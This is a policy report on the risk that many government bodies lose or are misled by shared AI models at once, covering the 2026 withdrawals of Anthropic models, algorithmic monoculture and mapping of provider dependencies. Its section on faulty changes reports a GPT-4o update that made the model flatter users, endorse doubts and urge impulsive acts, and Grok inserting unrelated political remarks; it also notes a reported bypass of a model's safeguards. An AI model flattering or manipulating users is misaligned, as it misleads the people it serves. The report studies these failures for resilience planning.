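# Provider caps, fallbacks and cross-agency exercises against the simultaneous failure of government AI systems

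## What it means for public AI systems to fail together

A correlated failure happens when several systems fail at the same time, or in the same way, because they share a cause. Government bodies now run this risk with their AI systems because more and more of them use general-purpose models, and only a few companies make the strongest ones. General-purpose models are programs trained on huge amounts of text, and they can draft letters, summarise files, search regulations and write code. If a tax office, a veterans' hospital and an army staff all use a model from the same provider (the company that supplies the model, directly or through a contractor), one fault at that company can affect all three at once.

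The harm from a simultaneous failure depends on what the systems do. A press office that loses its drafting tool works more slowly. The serious concern is critical systems, meaning those whose loss or error would stop or seriously harm an essential public function, such as paying benefits or dispatching ambulances.

### How far governments already depend on shared models

GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's shared AI platform, opened in December 2025 to about 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put its users at almost 1.7 million by early July. Later counts differ. On 22 September a senior official again gave 1.7 million, about half a million of them near-daily users, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more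 than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure. By either count, more than half of the department's people have used the platform.

Google's Gemini was the only commercial model on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform for almost nine months, until ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. OpenAI had been willing to join more than six months earlier, since its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) dates from 9 February. An official told Vincent that the department wants to avoid lock-in to any one vendor, and three models are better than one. But all users still share the platform itself, and the department keeps moving work onto it. In June the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, CDAO (2026), set a closing date for its separate policy-search tool, GAMECHANGER,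 while the replacement on GenAI.mil was still a test version. Such consolidation saves money, but it gradually removes the older tools that staff could have gone back to.

Civilian agencies list their AI uses each year. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, the list grew from 1,757 entries in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 2025 entries. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 367, ranging from clinical tools to benefits processing (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*), and it reported 215 "high-impact" uses, more than any other agency.

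These totals could overstate or understate how much agencies depend on the same large providers. Many entries are older kinds of software, such as predictive models, with no connection to those providers. At 11 agencies reviewed by GAO, the congressional auditor, generative AI made up 282 of 1,110 uses in 2024, about a quarter, up from 32 uses the year before. But *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), does not require agencies to list every use of off-the-shelf commercial products individually, and it exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from certifying those uses. The inventory is therefore weakest on products that many agencies are likely to share, such as office assistants bundled with commercial software.

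### The layers beneath a public AI system

Caseworkers at an imaginary benefits office use a chat window to summarise claims. The office bought it from a contractor, whose software sends each claim to a model that another company trained. The model runs in a cloud company's data centre, on specialised chips that most likely come from Nvidia.

Two agencies that look separate can share a dependency at any of these layers. They may use different contractors that send text to the same model, or different models that run in the same company's data centres. In *AI in Government*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, prue (2025) emphasises the chip layer, where one flaw in the built-in software of Nvidia's processors, or a break in their supply, could degrade systems from several model companies at once. The essay also warns about contractors such as Palantir, which work inside many agencies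 and increasingly build large models into their products. An agency could buy from three model companies and still depend on one contractor to connect them all.

A shortage of computing capacity can also be a shared cause of failure. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said capacity was short across the whole industry. If demand exceeds capacity, systems from different providers could slow down together even if nothing has broken.

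### Four kinds of shared failure

The simplest kind is an outage, in which the model stops answering. If a shared provider's login servers go down at nine on a Monday, the benefits office can't summarise claims, the tax helpline's assistant stops responding and customs officers lose their translation tool. Everyone notices within minutes, and the provider has a strong incentive to fix the fault quickly. The damage depends mostly on how long the outage lasts and whether staff can do the work some other way.

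Provider withdrawal is the loss of a working model for a legal, political or commercial reason. In early 2026, for example, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's Claude models after a dispute over contract terms. Engineers have no technical fault to repair in such cases, and the loss can last for months.

A faulty or malicious change is harder to see, because the system keeps running. The best-documented example is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, which made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its system prompt, the provider's standing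 instructions for every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week by OpenAI's count.

The reasons testing missed the flaw are more worrying than the flaw itself. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. Automated tests looked fine, and a trial with a small group of users went well. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went ahead. It also did not proactively announce the change, because it expected the change to be subtle.

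This happened in a consumer product, and OpenAI reports no harm to a public body. But an agency that uses whatever version the provider currently serves would have had a different model on Friday than on Wednesday, with no notice. Fixing the exact version would have protected it from this kind of update, at least until the provider retired that version. Such a change could also be deliberate. In May 2025 the Grok model, from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects, and prue names a compromised system prompt as one possible cause. An intruder, or an owner with an agenda, could reach every user as fast as OpenAI did when it reduced the effects of its mistake overnight, and by the same means.

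Finally, several models from different companies can give the same wrong answer. They have similar designs, learn from overlapping text and go through similar tuning, so they may share blind spots, and researchers have begun to measure how often they do. prue imagines a diplomatic crisis in which several governments' systems all read minor military drills as preparation for war, and officials, used to the systems being right, do not question the warning. prue calls this scenario somewhat absurd. It seems more likely that three agencies with three different providers would turn away the same families because all their models misread the same clause in a residence rule. Nothing would signal an error, and the agreement between the models would look like confirmation. People could catch such errors if enough of them still check, but an IT official at the US Agriculture Department has called keeping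 a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a field planted with a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this reliance may not improve decisions even in ordinary times, so there may be no such gain to offset the occasional worse disaster that the analogy suggests.

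In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the human evaluators err independently. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant still available. They prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a higher level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two firms together would hire better people if both used human evaluators.

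The proof depends on two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. The firm that chooses second must also be better off when the firm that chose first used a less accurate ranking.

A hypothetical case with three applicants shows the effect. Two would do the job equally well and one would do it badly. An agency's own reviewers rank the bad applicant first 30% of the time, second 40% and last 30%. A shared algorithm ranks the bad applicant first 10% of the time, second 60% and last 30%, so its first choice is good 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the reviewers.

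If both agencies use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on one list, and the bad applicant is among them 70% of the time (10% + 60%). If each agency uses its own reviewers, the first to hire picks the bad applicant 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases, the second agency hires the bad applicant if its list ranks them first (30%), or second behind the person the first agency hired (half of 40%). The total chance of a bad hire is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65%. The table shows the expected number of good hires.

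| What the two agencies use | Good hires, both together | Good hires, each agency |
|---|---|---|
| Both their own reviewers | 1.35 | 0.675 |
| One the algorithm, one its reviewers | 1.435 | 0.81 with the algorithm, 0.625 with reviewers |
| Both the shared algorithm | 1.30 | 0.65 |

Each agency does better by switching to the algorithm, whether the other has not switched (0.81 versus 0.675) or has (0.65 versus 0.625). So both switch, and each ends up worse off than when it started, with 0.65 instead of 0.675. Their combined result is best when only one of them uses the algorithm.

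The losses are small here, as they are in the published examples. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan found welfare about 4% lower in one case with three candidates, and a utility per firm of 0.551 instead of 0.552 in a case with three firms. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing an algorithm does no harm or even helps. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm picks its source of advice selfishly, the group still gets at least half of the best achievable total. The result holds if, roughly, every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The loss can grow without limit if there is no limit on how far rankings can violate that condition.

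The theorem is about rivals who choose from one pool, so it fits hiring, grants and the selection of contractors but has little bearing on a chatbot that explains tax forms. It is a weaker argument for spreading government work over several models than the risk of a simultaneous breakdown. The incentive it describes still applies, because each agency can make a sensible choice for itself and together they can produce a concentration that nobody would have chosen. Somebody therefore has to look at the agencies' choices together.

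### Where the defences come from

prue argued in June 2025 that governments should stop favouring single large models and buy a portfolio, with general models for open-ended work and smaller specialised ones for particular functions. For important decisions the essay suggests comparing the outputs of several models, with a human in charge. The rules would tighten with the stakes, so that national security, the courts and essential infrastructure face the strictest demands for diversity and independent testing. These are principles more than procedures. The essay sets no limit on any provider's share and does not describe how an agency would switch.

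Its main precedent is the second-source rule for American military chips. According to prue, from the 1960s through the 1980s the Defense Department required that at least two fabrication plants be able to make each critical part. This is broadly right, but the rule was more about having separate companies than separate plants. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, describes a requirement that suppliers develop a second domestic producer of an electronically and functionally identical part, in case the first had production problems or left the business. To comply, firms gave each other their designs and enough manufacturing knowledge to produce matching parts.

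That detail limits the analogy, because an identical part protects against interruption and withdrawal but has the same design flaws as the original. A second AI model from a rival company may well be unaffected by a faulty update to the first, but staff can't simply swap it in. They have to test their system again before they rely on it. The closest thing to a true second source would be one model that several companies can run.

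The other difference is that governments now have less bargaining power. By Mowery's figures, they bought all the integrated circuits that American firms sold in 1962 but only 10% in 1978. In 1980 the Pentagon tried to steer the industry again with a chip programme budgeted at a little over $200 million, but it spent nearly $900 million and missed its goals. Cohen, Leheny and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, likewise describe a department that could once direct the technology and no longer can. AI companies already have a mass market. The Defense Department has 3 million potential users, while 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in early 2025, though head counts understate what a large government contract is worth. A government can probably insist on diversity in what it buys, but making rival companies share their models would be much harder.

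Six measures follow from all this, in roughly the order in which an official would take them up:

- Mapping dependencies means finding out which critical systems share a provider, cloud or contractor. It prevents nothing by itself, but without it nobody knows the exposure to any of the four kinds of failure.
- Testing whether models err alike addresses the same wrong answer from several models, which buying from more companies may not cure.
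- A cap on provider share, the fraction of critical systems that depend on one provider, limits how many of them an interruption, a withdrawal or a faulty change can hit at once.
- A fallback is a second model, older software or a manual process that can take over. It works against interruption and withdrawal, and against a faulty change once somebody has noticed it.
- An agreed joint response matters most for faulty changes and shared wrong answers, where each agency may see only a few odd cases and the pattern appears when they compare notes.
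- Exercises rehearse the fallback and the joint response before a real failure, and can cover any of the four kinds if the organisers write the scenario for it.

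## What happened when public bodies lost an AI provider in 2026

The US government cut users off from models made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, twice in 2026. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In June, the Commerce Department restricted who could receive Anthropic's two newest models, and the company disabled them for every customer. Both cases were provider withdrawals, since the models still worked. They provide enough dates to estimate how long a public body takes to replace a model it relies on.

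### The order of 27 February

Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use it for any lawful purpose and would not accept a supplier's limits. Anthropic said it was asking only for narrow assurances.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive on Tuesday 24 February and gave the company until Friday to agree. Anthropic refused on Thursday, and on Friday 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Civilian agencies were not part of the dispute, so even one that was following it closely had about three days to guess that it might be affected.

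Reports differ on which agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, wrote that most did, while the Pentagon had six months because its military platforms already contained Claude. Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* reports that the Defense Department "and other agencies" had six months. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* reports that the whole government did, and WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* describes a six-month phase-out without limiting it to the Pentagon. The first account best fits what the agencies did next, though agencies with six months could also have stopped sooner.

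### Civilian agencies switched in days

On 2 March the Departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services (HHS) told their staff to stop using Claude. The Federal Housing Finance Agency and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did the same. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, removed Anthropic from its main catalogue and its USAi programme. It had also negotiated the discount deal through which federal agencies first obtained Claude. Buying through this shared channel made the model cheap and easy to adopt, but it also meant that one office could withdraw it from many buyers at once.

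HHS had the easiest switch. Its staff already had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, Washington Technology reported, so anyone who used Claude to draft or summarise could use one of those instead. The two tools served as backups, though HHS probably hadn't bought them for that purpose.

The State Department had to replace Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in StateChat, its internal chatbot, and switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now", according to a memo that Reuters saw on 2 March. The switch took no more than three days from the order, including a weekend. This was possible because StateChat is the department's own platform and runs on a supplier's model. The speed also suggests that the department already had some way to access OpenAI's models. The department asked employees who had built custom assistants on Claude to move to other tools by 6 March, a week after the order.

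Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* reports that the training data for the replacement model, GPT-4.1, ended in May 2024, 13 months before Claude's ended in June 2025. (The date for Claude comes from an unnamed source.) GPT-4.1's training data therefore missed events that matter to diplomats, such as Trump's election win in November 2024 and the fall of the Assad government in Syria that December. Staff can make up for this by giving the model recent documents, but only if they know they need to. Training dates are also a crude measure of quality, and don't show whether GPT-4.1 summarised cables or translated worse than Claude did.

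As reported, the Treasury and housing announcements said that use would stop but named no replacement, so they show only how fast an agency can switch a product off. The contracts could also be small. One State Department bureau had placed an order with Anthropic in February for $18,960. An official who sorted contracts by value to find important dependencies would have missed it, although a small contract can support work that many people rely on.

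### Access returned, but only for some

In March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had labelled it a supply-chain risk under two different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked one of the labels and Trump's order to the agencies. She delayed the ruling's effect for a week and left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, the Associated Press reported in *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon’s ‘Orwellian notion’* (2026). By 6 April, 38 days after Trump's order, federal workers were receiving notices that they could log back in to Claude for Government, according to Swift's *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (2026).

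Two days later the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other label while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military gets AI during a war, and sided with the government. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) published the text. The news site MeriTalk explained that contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defence contracts.

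The later rulings split the same way. On 27 August Lin set aside the label before her. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) criticised her decision for giving too little weight to the military's need for certainty about a critical supplier. Her case concerned a military procurement law, while the Washington case concerned a separate supply-chain statute, according to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the second label by a vote of 2–1, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States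 Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

For planning, the uncertainty matters more than who was right. On 2 March no agency could know whether Claude would be unavailable for five weeks or permanently, so a stopgap that was tolerable for a few days might have to serve for years. When access returned, agencies had to decide whether to move staff who had just learned new tools back to Claude, while a pending appeal might end access again.

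### Classified systems took months

The order caused problems for the classified systems, where Claude had been the first model of its kind. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". The order did not affect GenAI.mil, which is unclassified and at that time ran only on Gemini. The department had two providers, but a classified system that could run only one of them could not switch to the other.

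On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic products as soon as practical and within 180 days at most, by 2 September. The military kept using Claude in the meantime. On 17 March, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley's estimate that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products being used in operations in Iran.

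On the evening of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its technology on the department's classified network, so the lack of a contract did not hold up the switch. The harder part was replacing Claude inside other companies' software, above all the Maven Smart System, a command platform owned by the data company Palantir. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes how Maven holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, along with AI tools that turn the data into targeting recommendations. In a system like this, other software depends on the form of the model's answers, and people may act on those answers with lethal force. When the model changes, engineers typically have to rewrite the instructions they tuned for the old one, connect the new one to the data, and test the whole system again.

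On 8 June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

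If Maven's move could not start before mid-April and had finished "months" before 10 September, it probably ended between late April and early July, roughly two to four months after the order. The classified systems together took 195 days from the order to reach the 90% mark. By then the department was eight days past its own 180-day deadline, with about a tenth of the work still to move, despite strong political pressure and rivals eager for the business.

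Michael's 90% figure warrants caution because he played a leading part in the dispute and had publicly attacked Anthropic's chief executive, so he had every reason to report a smooth exit. It is also unclear whether the figure refers to systems, users or volume of work. If it refers to systems, the remaining tenth could include the most important ones, since the hardest systems to move tend to come last. On 26 October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. However, the two news reports they link to for the struggle date from March, when the work had barely begun. Their essay doesn't refute Michael's claim of progress, but it is a reason not to treat his end-of-September forecast as proof that the move is complete.

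The evidence on quality is just as thin. Michael reported that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Some of any improvement may be due to comparing new models with an older one. By contrast, an unnamed official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes at home, with a personal Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or to use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox. Staff who lose a model may also lose the tools around it, and they will not always distinguish between the two when they complain.

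### The shutdown of 12 June

The second withdrawal began after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, one of Anthropic's two newest models, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes what followed as a 24-hour scramble. The government cited national security. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other companies' models, which faced no such restriction, could produce similar results.

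At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required the company to have a licence to provide Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic concluded it could comply only by disabling both models for everybody, and did so that night. The shutdown came less than seven hours after the letter, and most customers probably learned of the letter only when the models stopped working.

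The company's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days.

The shutdown applied to all customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), so any US agency that used either model lost it. Public bodies abroad were in a weaker position. The order treated officials of allied governments like any other foreign person, so if Anthropic had found a reliable way to check nationality, American agencies might have kept the models while a British ministry lost them. The ministry would also have had less say in Washington about when it got them back.

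An older Claude model was not always good enough for customers who had built a product on the new models. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order on 23 June and told the court that losing access was eroding its viability. The claim is plausible for a product that needs abilities only the newest models have, though a company that is suing has reason to stress the harm. A public body that uses the strongest model because weaker ones fail at the task would face the same problem.

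### How the switching times compare

The February case belongs in two columns, because civilian chat tools and classified military systems had such different experiences.

| | Civilian chat tools, February | Classified military systems, February | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None for most agencies | About six months | Under seven hours |
| Scope | All Anthropic products | All Anthropic products, including in contractors' defence work | Two models, for all customers worldwide |
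| Time to a working substitute | Immediate at HHS; about 3 days for StateChat; a 7-day deadline for State's custom tools | Roughly 2 to 4 months for Maven; over 6 months for the whole | Immediate for chat users who could accept an older Claude model; longer for products built on the new ones |
| Loss of quality | Training data 13 months older at State | None, according to Michael | A less powerful model |
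| Already in place | ChatGPT and Gemini at HHS; State's own chat platform | Only one model in use | Anthropic's older models, and other companies' models |
| Length of the loss | About five weeks, until the injunction restored access | Still in force after the September ruling | 18 days for Fable 5 |

The main difference is how deeply the model is built into other software. A person who types questions into a chat window can adapt to a new model in an afternoon, but switching models in a system that feeds the answers to other programs takes engineering and testing, which took months for the classified systems. Secrecy and the risks of targeting surely slowed that work, so a civilian benefits system might move faster. But the well-documented civilian moves in March involved general-purpose chat tools, so they show little about how quickly an agency could replace a model that helps decide claims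 or dispatch ambulances.

Neither case combined short notice with systems that are hard to move. The Pentagon had months of notice and kept using Claude while it worked on the replacement, even in a war. With the notice that customers got in June, Maven would have lost its language model on the first night. By the estimate above, the gap could have lasted two to four months, or less with an emergency effort. The Pentagon's experience therefore shows how long migration takes, but little about how well the military would cope without a model in the meantime.

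Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review such security claims within 72 hours and then choose a proportionate remedy, such as a patch or narrower access, before a full shutdown. If the agency told customers when a review began, three days would be enough for a switch like StateChat's but would do almost nothing for a system like Maven. Such reviews could make sudden withdrawals rarer, but operators of deeply embedded systems would still need a replacement that they had built and tested beforehand.

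Both cases were also in some ways easier to handle than a technical failure. Other providers' models worked normally throughout. In February only one government's users and some of its contractors had to move, so rivals did not have to absorb all of Anthropic's customers. If a large provider broke down worldwide, all its customers would look for spare capacity in the same hour, and a fallback that works well for one agency might be too slow to use. With a faulty update, it would also be less clear when to switch than it was in these two withdrawals. An ordinary outage would probably end sooner, though, perhaps before a long migration was worth starting.

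The US government also caused both losses. In February it set the timetable itself and could have extended the deadline if the military had been in real danger. A city, a hospital or a foreign ministry has no such power over a provider that goes bankrupt, changes its terms or receives an order from another state.

Even with that control, the government had not worked out in advance how far the order would reach. Hegseth declared on 27 February that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, effective immediately. Contractors began looking for their dependence on Anthropic after they had lost permission to use it. The Professional Services Council, their trade group, told Washington Technology that companies would now have to assess their reliance on Anthropic and search their supply chains for it.

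## Finding which critical systems depend on the same provider

Three days after Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, HHS told its divisions' technology chiefs to start contingency planning focused on "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives", according to an email quoted in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. Outsiders had little information, and Axios reporters compiled the list of affected agencies in *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* from press reports and public inventories.

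To prepare a list of shared dependencies before a failure, officials identify the government's AI systems, rank them by the harm that would follow if they stopped or made errors, record the model, version, cloud company and contractor behind each, and count how many systems share each item. A central office has to do the counting, because an agency that sees only its own systems can't tell how many systems elsewhere use the same model.

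### Ranking systems by harm

Officials need to ask what happens if each system stops, and what happens if it keeps running but gives wrong answers. A system is critical if either failure would have serious consequences. If a tool that flags suspicious benefit claims stops for a week, investigators open fewer cases and catch up later, but if it wrongly flags thousands of claimants, families may miss their rent. A ranking based only on outages would put this tool near the bottom.

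For outages, officials can borrow a scale from European financial regulation. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks from their technology suppliers and keep a register of those suppliers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the forms. For each function that a supplier supports, the firm enters a target restoration time in hours. If the function is critical, the firm also rates its reliance on the service on a four-step scale from "not significant" to "full reliance". Full reliance means a disruption would interrupt the function immediately, severely and for a long time. One step below, "material reliance" means a disruption lasting more than a few minutes or hours would do significant but manageable damage.

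A benefits office could use these definitions almost unchanged. But they cover only disruption, so it would have to add its own rating for errors.

### What the US inventories contain

The obvious starting point in the United States is the federal inventory of AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 3,611 entries from 56 agencies. OMB tells agencies to include AI embedded in other software and AI that third parties developed for them. Agencies must also say whether each use is "high-impact", a label that triggers minimum risk-management rules. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact systems, excluding 110 designated "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which a simple text search would wrongly include.

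These 445 are a sensible place to start, but they are not a list of critical systems. The high-impact label mainly concerns how an AI's output affects people's rights and safety, so it can miss a system whose answers do little harm but whose failure stops an office from working. Agencies also differ substantially in how they disclose high-impact uses, according to FedScoop. Reporting habits probably affect the totals too. NASA's count rose by about 2,260% in a year to 425, which accounts for more than a fifth of the government-wide increase. In an earlier audit, GAO recommended that 15 of the 23 civilian agencies it reviewed add required information to their inventories.

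The larger problem for mapping is that OMB's form has a field for the vendor's name but none for the model, its version, the cloud company or any subcontractor. Some agencies volunteer these details. NASA, for example, wrote that two of its chatbots used Claude Sonnet 3.5. About half of the 20 agencies' inventories that FedScoop reviewed mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which the reporters considered "almost certainly an undercount".

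The Treasury Department's inventory didn't mention Claude, although roughly 100 of its engineers were using Anthropic products for coding. The omission may have been within the rules, because generating code is one of 20 common uses, along with drafting documents and summarising reports, that agencies can report once, without individual entries. The Treasury's engineers moved to other tools easily, so the gap did little harm. But someone using the inventory to find Anthropic's customers would have missed the department.

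### What the DORA register adds

DORA's register is better than the US inventories for tracing suppliers. The supplier that signs the contract with the bank has rank 1, its subcontractors have rank 2, and so on. The bank also records who supplies whom, so a supervisor can follow the chain down. Companies need a standard identification code, and the bank must name each supplier's ultimate parent company. This avoids a problem in the US inventories, where agencies type vendor names as free text and may enter one company as "AWS", "Amazon" or "Amazon Web Services".

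For suppliers behind critical functions, the bank also has to assess how hard they would be to replace and whether it has identified an alternative and has an exit plan. To limit paperwork, firms generally list only subcontractors that support critical or important functions and whose disruption would impair the service. A government could sensibly adopt the same limit, since tracing every supplier behind a meeting-transcription tool would take a lot of work for little benefit.

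| What the map needs | US federal inventory | DORA register |
|---|---|---|
| Direct supplier | Name, as free text | Standard code and parent company |
| Subcontractors | No field | Yes, mainly for critical functions |
| Model and version | No field | No field |
| Harm if the system stops | High-impact label only | Reliance, impact and target recovery time |
| Harm if the system errs | High-impact label; impact assessment for deployed high-impact uses | No separate rating |
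| Ways to replace it | One question about a fail-safe, for deployed high-impact uses | Difficulty of replacement, alternatives, exit plan |
| Timing | Yearly, with updates encouraged | Date of last update |

European supervisors have already combined the firms' registers to identify critical providers across the financial sector. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how they collected the registers, assessed which suppliers mattered most and were hardest to replace, and gave those companies a chance to respond. On 18 November 2025 they named 19 critical providers, which now face direct supervision. So thousands of separate lists can show which providers a sector depends on when the law prescribes one format and somebody has the power to collect them. DORA covers financial firms, so a government would have to set a common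 format for its own agencies and give somebody the power to collect their registers.

None of the register's 19 types of service is specific to AI, however, so a model could appear under software, cloud platforms or data analysis, among many unrelated products. The 19 critical providers include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They gave no timetable.

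### Models inside other companies' products

The best-documented hidden dependency is the use of Anthropic's Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System. Someone who looked up the Maven contract would have found Palantir's name, but not necessarily Anthropic's. Vincent reported that Anthropic's technology was also deeply intertwined with other major vendors' systems.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had a longer chain of suppliers. Its cybersecurity centre reviewed possible incidents with a product from Andesite AI, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Bedrock, Amazon's service for accessing other companies' models. If the department bought the product directly, a DORA-style register would list Andesite at rank 1, Amazon at rank 2 and Anthropic at rank 3. The department named all three in its inventory entry, but the form allowed it to write only "Andesite AI". Few readers would then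 have guessed that an order against Anthropic affected the department.

A contractor can also be the shared dependency. FedScoop reported that the State Department's chatbot, StateChat, also uses Palantir's technology. Maven and StateChat both switched away from Claude in 2026 but, as far as is known, still depend on Palantir. It is unclear how badly a failure at Palantir would affect StateChat.

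Officials have to ask contractors which AI providers their products depend on, because the agencies' own contracts don't show it. A useful contract clause would require each contractor to name every outside model its product calls, the company that hosts it, and any model it switches to under load, and to give notice before changing any of them. Contractors may object that their choice of model is a trade secret. An agency can reasonably keep this information confidential, but needs it to plan. The agency can test a contractor's answer by blocking the named model in a copy of the system and seeing what stops working.

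A finished map would show an attacker which company to hit to do the most damage, which is a good reason to publish only totals and restrict the details. But that risk doesn't justify not making the map, since a capable attacker can piece much of it together from press reports, as Axios did in February.

### Why the denominator matters

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike would look like a minor dependency if judged by that figure alone.

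The update hit under 1% of Windows machines, but many of those machines ran essential services. The US Social Security Administration closed all its local offices to the public, though its phone line and most of its online services stayed open, according to Federal News Network's *SSA shutters local Social Security offices due to global IT outage* (2024). In England, the outage disrupted the appointment and patient-record system in most family doctors' practices, as Reuters' *England’s health bookings system down but emergency services working, NHS says* reported.

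The effects on emergency services varied from city to city. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) reports that 911 staff in Phoenix and Portland could answer calls but could not use their computerised dispatch systems. Police in Middletown, Ohio, warned the public that 911 calls were not getting through. Firefighters in Columbus could not receive dispatch information in their vehicles. Other places reported no effect on 911.

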